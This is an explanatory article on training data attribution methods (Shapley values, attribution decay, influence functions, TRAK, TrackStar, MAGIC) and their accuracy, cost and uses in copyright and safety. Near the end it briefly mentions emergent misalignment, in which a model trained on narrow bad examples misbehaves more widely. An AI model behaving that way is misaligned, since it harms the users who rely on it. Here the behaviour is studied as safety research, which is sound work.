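Wang and colleagues conclude that some data owners should receive a share of royalties even when an output does not closely resemble their work. The test supports a weaker claim, that a passage can help a model predict a text that shares hardly any words with it. A high-ranking passage may still account for only a tiny share of the credit. GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the credit is for helping GPT-2 predict another model's text, not for anything GPT-2 generated.

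About 16% of the training passages had negative values. Removing them let a new model reach the same test loss in about 25% fewer training steps, so the values are useful for choosing data. Using them to set payments is awkward because someone would have to decide whether the owners of passages with negative values owe money.

The formulas also assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers often use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update. Wang and colleagues used the simpler formulas as a stand-in for Adam's. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) proposes an extension to Adam.

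Wang and colleagues prefer Shapley values to datamodels partly because only the Shapley value satisfies four axioms of fair division. That is a good reason if one accepts the axioms and the choice of utility function. But the axioms don't determine whether contributors should be paid according to how much their data lowers the loss on some text.

### Attribution decay in image generators

In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford published evidence that credit for individual works may mostly vanish in large image generators. They studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they found that the more images such a model trains on, the less any one image affects a given output. They call this attribution decay.

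The researchers built "diffusion ensembles" to measure this without repeated retraining. An ensemble has many components, each trained on a different slice of the data. To see what the ensemble would have produced without a certain image, the researchers switch off every component trained on that image and generate the output again. This gives an exact counterfactual for the ensemble, whereas a datamodel gives an estimate.

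For each generated image, they removed pieces of the training data one at a time and measured how much the image changed. They call the largest of these changes the "counterfactual radius". A radius near zero means no single removal made a noticeable difference.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on datasets of 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The radius shrank as the datasets grew, following an inverse power law. With large datasets, they could often remove all of one artist's works, or all the photographs of one person, and get nearly the same output.

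Ensembles might behave differently from ordinary diffusion models, so the researchers compared them with 24 conventional models trained on the same data and found that the ensembles' images were about as good. They also trained 1,282 separate models at small scale, leaving data out in the ordinary way, and saw the same decay. It persisted when they removed a fixed fraction of the data instead of a single item. This is solid evidence for models of the sizes they tested, but commercial generators are far larger, and the trend would have to continue well beyond those sizes to apply to them. Nobody yet knows whether it holds for large language models.

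### Whether a zero effect settles who deserves credit

Dai argues that if no single removal changes an image, it makes little sense to attribute the image to any one piece of data. This is right for prediction, but it does not show that the contributors deserve nothing. Removing either of the two identical images has no effect, but removing both changes the answer. Similarly, voters together decide an election won by a thousand votes, even though no single vote does.

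Removing enough training images would certainly change a model's output, but how many is an open question. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) reports an experiment on CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10. After researchers removed the 1,000 training images that their method ranked as most influential and retrained the model, one generated car turned into something between a car and a horse. Removing 1,000 random images made little visible difference. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) also reports clear changes after targeted removals of this size. But 1,000 images are at least a tenth of CIFAR-2, and removing that many from a dataset of millions might have very little effect.

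An artist can also influence a model's images even after the artist's own work is removed from the training data. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) discusses David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. If a developer removed every Hockney from the training data, parodies of the painting and glimpses of it in other pictures might still be enough for a model to generate something similar. The measured effect of Hockney's own works could then be close to zero even though the generated image owed a lot to him.

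Methods that work on groups of training examples come closer to what an artist would want to know. *GUDA*, presented at ICML in 2026, estimates the effect of leaving out a whole group, such as an artistic style, by briefly training the existing model further instead of retraining from scratch. Such estimates may not yet be good enough to decide who gets paid. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues write in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (2026) that current attribution methods are too unreliable for real-world use.

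Attribution decay could still matter in court. Disney and other studios have sued the image generator Midjourney, and *The New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, as Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) notes. A defendant could argue that an output cannot infringe a work if removing that work from the training data would not have changed the output. According to MIT, Gifford thinks companies that want to make this argument should first redesign their models so that they can demonstrate it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, is more cautious, saying that reliable attribution would show whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence, but that courts will need other ways to tell if it fails for the models people care about.

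The headline of Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* overstates the finding when it goes on to call such proof "impossible". A developer's records may show that a work was in the training data, whatever its effect on any output, and many artists object to the training itself. Developers would also benefit from taking more work if the argument were based only on outputs. As Dai told Yavuz, if training on people's data counts as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

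## Accuracy and cost in large models

Choosing and deleting data both depend on how well an attribution method predicts the results of training. In 2024, Ilyas and his co-authors described a trade-off between accuracy and compute. Regression-based datamodels predicted well, but in *Scaling to deep learning* they estimated that a decent linear datamodeling score (LDS) on CIFAR-10 takes about 10,000 trained models. The researchers trained more than 4 million models for all the experiments in the 2022 paper, according to their post *Predicting Predictions with Datamodels*. Nobody can train a large language model 10,000 times, and many popular methods that use only one or a few trained models predicted poorly.

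### Influence functions and where they fail

Many of these faster methods start from the influence function, which statisticians developed for simpler models. Suppose that training finds the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest total loss, $\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$. Removing example $j$ moves this lowest point to $\theta_{-j}$, and the influence function approximates the move:

$$\theta_{-j} - \theta \approx H^{-1} \nabla \ell_j(\theta), \qquad H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla^2 \ell_i(\theta)$$

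Here $\nabla \ell_j(\theta)$ is the gradient of the removed example's loss, and $H$, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves. When the loss curves more sharply, removing an example moves the parameters less, because the loss on the other examples would rise faster. Multiplying the estimated parameter change by the gradient of a prediction gives the approximate change in that prediction.

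Suppose a model with one parameter estimates the average of 1, 2 and 6 as 3 by minimising the sum of half the squared distance to each number. The gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 3, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 lowers the estimate by 1, to 2. The true new average is 1.5. The prediction is inaccurate because the formula is meant for slight changes, and removing the 6 drops a third of the data. With 50,000 numbers, the predicted change from removing one would be off by only 0.002%.

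The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. Neither assumption holds for neural networks. Their loss has many low points, the random seed affects where training ends up, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a low point. The Hessian may then have no well-defined inverse. Storing the Hessian is also impractical, since it has $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion parameters.

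In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied the formula to neural networks anyway, and for small ones its estimates matched retraining remarkably well. Ilyas and his co-authors list three problems that later researchers found:

- The estimates are fragile. They depend on technical settings such as regularisation, and they generally get worse as networks become wider or deeper.
- They can fail a very easy check. If a researcher scores training images from both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for their influence on a CIFAR-10 photograph, the top images often come from MNIST.
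- In deep networks, the formula may not estimate the effect of removing an example at all.

Juhan Bae and colleagues identified the third problem. As *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises their analysis, practical influence calculations can track a "proximal response", roughly how the model would change if it had to stay close to its current state. This differs from what a developer would learn by retraining, though it is still meaningful. The original method had a very low LDS when Ilyas and his co-authors scored it on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They add that it could still be useful for purposes other than prediction.

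### TRAK

Ilyas and several colleagues, including Park and Georgiev, introduced TRAK in 2023. It replaces the neural network with a simpler model for which the influence formula does work:

1. Linearise the network. If $g(x)$ is the gradient of the trained network's output on input $x$, a small shift $\Delta$ in the parameters changes that output by about $g(x) \cdot \Delta$. Treating this approximation as exact gives a linear model that describes each input by its gradient.
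2. Shrink the gradients. Each has as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter list. Random projection roughly preserves the distances and angles between gradients.
3. Apply the influence formula to the small linear model.
4. Repeat this for several trained models and average the results, which reduces the noise.

With $k$ models, TRAK needs $k$ gradients for each training example and each query. A handful of models is enough, which makes TRAK orders of magnitude faster than regression. The main alternative, EK-FAC, keeps the original formula but simplifies the Hessian, partly by treating the network's layers as independent. In the tutorial's comparison, TRAK did better on images and EK-FAC did better on language. In some cases, these methods came close to regression.

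Attribution scores that come close to regression are still far from reliable. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) found that TRAK reached an LDS of only about 0.21 for large ImageNet classifiers. The scores can also be unstable. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TRAK and a third method, TracIn, gave inconsistent results when the researchers shuffled the order of the training data.

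### Tracing facts in an 8-billion-parameter model

Researchers test attribution methods with questions such as which training text led a language model to complete "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with "USA". They use these questions because they can check whether the texts a method picks state the fact.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran this test at a much larger scale than before. Earlier work on models with billions of parameters had searched only a small part of the pretraining data, for fewer than 100 outputs. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, used an 8-billion-parameter model and 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, compares gradients much as TRAK does, but first scales each gradient to length one so that long or unusual passages don't dominate. It also gives less weight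 to what the test questions share, such as their wording.

They measured how high each method ranked a sentence that states the fact, on a scale where 1 means always first and 0.5 could mean always second. They also measured how much the probability of the right answer rose when the finished model was trained for one more step on a chosen sentence, averaged over each method's top ten. The candidates were 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia.

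| Source of sentences | Ranking of sentences that state the fact | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (text search by shared words) | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52% |

TRAK's results show that small tests can overstate a method's accuracy. TRAK scored 0.401 when the researchers gave it only 300 wrong candidates per fact, as earlier studies had, but its score collapsed on the full set. They attribute the collapse largely to the lack of scaling and the type of gradient TRAK used.

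More surprisingly, sentences stating a fact often had less effect on the model than other sentences. BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding statements of the fact but much worse at finding text that changed the model's answer. This held when the researchers searched all 365 million passages of the model's actual training data. For the question of where Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top passage was about a professor named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed Addis Ababa from the first name alone. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage was about his birth in Amsterdam. These results support the tutorial's distinction between text that corroborates an answer and text that affects it.

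But the second measure shows what would push the finished model further towards an answer, which may differ from what originally taught it the answer. If the model learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, another sentence saying so will produce only a small gradient and hardly change the model. Chang and colleagues suspect that this "saturation" occurs with the most common facts. The measure also favours TrackStar over BM25, because a training step follows a gradient and TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients. Removing the passages and retraining would be a fairer test, but at this scale it would take far too much compute.

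The test also shows how attribution might help with debugging. The model gave 1,592 answers that didn't match the answer key, and for 28.5% of them TrackStar found a training passage that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were right. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the key said comedian.

### Differentiating a whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly with metagradients, which were later used to design privacy canaries.

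Give each training example a data weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. Let $f(w)$ be the trained model's output on one query. If the starting parameters and the order of the data are fixed, $f$ has no randomness left, and it has a gradient with respect to the data weights. MAGIC predicts the output for other data weights from this gradient:

$$\hat{f}(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w = \mathbf{1}} (w_i - 1)$$

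This method is a linear datamodel whose weights come from calculus rather than regression. It works backwards from the final model. At each training step, it reloads the model as it was at that point, calculates how the examples in that batch affected the final output, and carries the calculation back to the previous step. Saving every intermediate model would take too much storage, so the method saves a few and recomputes the rest.

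A model with one parameter shows what the method captures. The parameter starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards one example. Example A is 2 and example B is 6. Training on A and then B takes the parameter from 0 to 1 and then to 3.5. The derivative is 0.5 for A, because the second step partly overwrote A's effect, and 2.5 for B. MAGIC therefore predicts 3 without A and 1 without B, and both are exactly right. Without either example, MAGIC predicts 0.5, but the true answer is 0.

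In real networks too, MAGIC is almost perfect for small removals and worse for large ones. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the 125-million-parameter GPT-2, and Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma. When they dropped a random 1% of the data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods, and 0.97 on Gemma, where existing methods did no better than guessing. Part of this gap may arise because TRAK was built to predict an average over training runs, and this test scores it on a single run. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, which the LDS doesn't measure. Its LDS fell as they dropped more of the data, up to 20%.

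Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, that is 15 minutes on a single GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long. But TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their work for the next image, and MAGIC has to start again. Running MAGIC on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take as much compute as at least 30,000 training runs, more than the regression it is supposed to improve on. MAGIC is therefore suited to answering a few important questions.

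MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning a small change in the data weights has a small effect on the gradient. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and adjusting them can take work. A simple fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't measure the effect of the data used in those steps. Both language models in the tests were already pretrained, so the results cover only fine-tuning data.

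### One run or all possible runs

If the one-parameter model trains on B first and then A, its parameter goes from 0 to 3 and then to 2.5. Without A it would have ended at 3, so A lowers the result by 0.5, whereas in the original order A raised it by 0.5. A's average effect over the two orders is zero, even though A changes the result in both.

MAGIC gives the answer for the order that actually occurred, as the tutorial's "single model counterfactual" problem requires. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues aim instead to predict the whole range of results. They treat training as drawing one model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and study how removing an example changes that distribution. In the toy case, the result with A is equally likely to be 2.5 or 3.5, and without A it is always 3, so removing A leaves the average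 unchanged but makes training more repeatable. They found real examples of this kind in MNIST, where their method predicted that removal would change the variance a lot and the average only a little, and retraining confirmed this.

Attributing the behaviour of a single model is compatible with attributing the average behaviour over many training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that repeating a perfect single-model method over many seeds would give the average, but that one model's behaviour could not be recovered from the average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do something similar, differentiating through many training runs to estimate a distribution. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that influence functions approximate this kind of differentiation when training lasts long enough, even if the loss has many low points. This partly answers the doubt about what influence functions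 estimate in deep networks.

Outsiders still usually cannot use MAGIC, because it requires the original data, its order and the intermediate states of the training run, and a company that releases only a finished model provides none of these. An independent auditor therefore could not answer the question about a particular release of GPT-4, though its developer could, at least in principle.

### Larger runs in 2026

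In June 2026, researchers led by the non-profit lab EleutherAI released the first open-source version of MAGIC. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, repeated the GPT-2 test with 50 queries and 400 retrained models:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

SOURCE is a compromise that divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature of the loss as constant within each. This comparison is good evidence that MAGIC's accuracy doesn't depend on its inventors' own code. It is also relevant to the fact-tracing results, since the method that scales to 8 billion parameters scored lowest here, possibly because it compresses gradients heavily to save space.

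The team then ran MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model whose original developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data. The team fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens (word fragments), mostly from a dataset that contains such material, and asked which tokens had improved the model's score on a biosecurity test. They treated the whole test as one query, which avoided MAGIC's largest computational demand. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for retraining without a random 10%.

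That is a convincing check on a much larger model than Ilyas and Engstrom used. However, the researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and they did not compare MAGIC with a simpler filter, such as one based on biology terms. A full pretraining run involves far more data, and using three to five times its compute is infeasible for most purposes.

### Using small models as stand-ins

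If training data affected small and large models in the same way, a developer could run the attribution on a small one. The DsDm project relied on this shortcut. Khaddaj and colleagues, two of whom worked on DsDm, tested the assumption. They trained language models of various sizes on ten datasets and checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss also did so for a 760-million-parameter model.

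Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute, tracked the large model closely on most tests. Some of the small models were useful even on tests where they did no better than random guessing, because their loss still moved in the right direction. With 370 times less compute, the match became poor on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The match was also less consistent for individual SQuAD questions than for the average across them.

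The researchers got a similar result for attribution itself. Computing TRAK scores with ImageNet classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller than the target model lowered the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19. This small drop is limited reassurance, because the LDS was already low. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate methods might transfer differently.

In their fact-tracing study, Chang and colleagues found that as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, the most influential passages were more likely to state the fact in question. A small model that guesses a city from a first name may depend on different passages than a large model that has learned the fact. Small models therefore seem a reasonable guide to which broad sources of text to train on, but a riskier guide to why a large model gave a particular answer.

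### From research to ordinary use

In July 2024, Ilyas and his co-authors wrote in *Data attribution in the wild* that attribution had "not really found adoption in production settings". They gave three reasons: few practitioners knew of it as a debugging tool, academics often saw it as a way to describe models rather than improve them, and the methods were not accurate enough to rely on in large models. They considered none of these obstacles fundamental and expected attribution to become a standard part of machine learning within 5 to 10 years.

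MAGIC has since gone a long way towards solving the accuracy problem for fine-tuning, and Bergson gives practitioners tools they didn't have in 2024. Data attribution also shows signs of practical value for safety. Quirke and colleagues describe a 2025 study of emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. The researchers had a language model grade the misbehaviour, used Bergson to trace it to training examples, and removed those examples. This worked about as well as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text, and sometimes better. Other researchers are reducing the compute required. *Concept Influence*, from the safety research group FAR.AI, traces behaviours using directions in a model's internal activations, and its approximations run more than 20 times faster than gradient-based methods with competitive results.

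These research results don't show that companies use attribution routinely. The tutorial also lists attribution across the several training stages of modern language models as an open problem. Reinforcement learning makes it harder because the model generates some of its own training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* explains that removing one early example could change what the model writes later, and therefore what it learns from. A method that holds the rest of the data fixed would miss that effect. The forecast looks realistic for fine-tuning, where a developer controls the whole run and repeating it is practical. For pretraining, it depends on a method that combines something like MAGIC's accuracy with TrackStar's scale, and nobody has yet demonstrated one.
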